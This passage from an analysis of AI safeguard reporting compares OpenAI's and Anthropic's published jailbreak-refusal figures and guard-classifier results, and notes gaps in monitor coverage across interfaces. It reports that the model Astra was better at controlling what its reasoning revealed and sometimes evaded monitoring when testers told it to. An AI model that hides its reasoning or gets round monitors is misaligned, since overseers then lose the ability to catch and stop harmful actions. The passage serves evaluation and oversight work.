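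The restrictions on cybersecurity work are much tighter. Astra was tested on tasks that defenders need, with and without Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for verified defenders. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that required writing one, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on authorized tests that imitate an attacker.

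Few users write proof-of-concept exploits, so these refusals would barely affect an overall rate. OpenAI addresses this by verifying people instead of inferring their intentions from each request. This reduces how much the guard must infer from the text, but it also gives attackers more reason to steal accounts with special access. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

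### Testing the model and testing the system

Many of the highest figures in system cards come from tests of the protected model without its guard. OpenAI tested its models this way with a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacker it had not used to produce training data. The table compares those results with SecureBio's tests of the guarded systems.

| Test | Guard running | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
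|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks, high-risk biology | No | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Fixed jailbreaks, cybersecurity | No | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests | Yes | 66.2% | 82.9% |

The biology refusal rates with and without the guard don't show how much the guard helped, because they come from different requests. Astra's rate is 97.3% without the guard and 82.9% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is much higher with the guard. OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, which explains much of Sol's low rate without the guard. SecureBio decided for itself which requests a system should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them.

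To measure what a guard adds, a developer has to run the same attacks with and without it. Anthropic did this for its first generation of classifiers and found that the jailbreak success rate was 86% without them and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though this result is for an older system and a particular set of attacks.

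OpenAI reports only half of this comparison for ChatGPT agent. On difficult prompts from expert red-teamers, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. That left 12.1% for the guard to stop, but the system card does not report how many it caught. The monitor's recall of 83.8% can't be used to estimate this, because it was measured on a different set of examples.

### Traffic that the gate does not cover

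A gate's results apply only to the systems where it runs. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI ran retrospective tests and concluded that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This implies that those safeguards were not protecting the system involved. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training, internal testing and public use.

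Coverage can also vary between interfaces to the same model. For Astra, OpenAI added a separate monitor for harmful actions that the model takes without the user's authorization. The monitor does not run on one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests have nothing linking them into one conversation, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work. Even with full coverage, a harmful action may finish before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the agent.

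This monitor uses the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning could become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. FAR.AI's earlier warning about relying on the agent's reasoning is therefore more relevant to Astra, the newer model, even though OpenAI found it better behaved overall.

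### Figures that companies do not publish

OpenAI keeps a fuller safeguards report for internal use and publishes only a summary, partly because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds, policy text and working jailbreaks, but a weaker one for withholding overall error rates, since an attacker learns little from a monitor's average recall or the share of harmless traffic it blocks. OpenAI's published tests of its monitor use deliberately difficult examples, so outsiders cannot tell from them how many ordinary users the gate refuses.

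Anthropic publishes refusal rates for production traffic but does not break them down by type of user. It also does not report how often its probe flags harmless scientific requests, which would matter more to a research laboratory than the overall rate of 0.050%. The red-teaming results are for models that the company has since surpassed. Its figures for the newer Fable 5, such as blocking one reported technique in over 99% of cases, measure the effect of particular updates, not the gate's overall recall.

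Kramár and colleagues broke down Google DeepMind's results for Gemini by type of prompt, which makes a probe's weak points easier to find than a single average would. But the rates come from test sets and do not measure how much production traffic a complete gate refuses.

These differences make it impossible to rank the companies' gates from their published figures. A fair ranking would require testing every gate with the same attackers, questions and limit on false refusals. Until such a test exists, a customer can ask a vendor for the false positive rate on traffic like the customer's own, recall on attacks that get past the protected model, and the results of any outside test of the final configuration. A vendor could provide all three without revealing how to defeat the gate.
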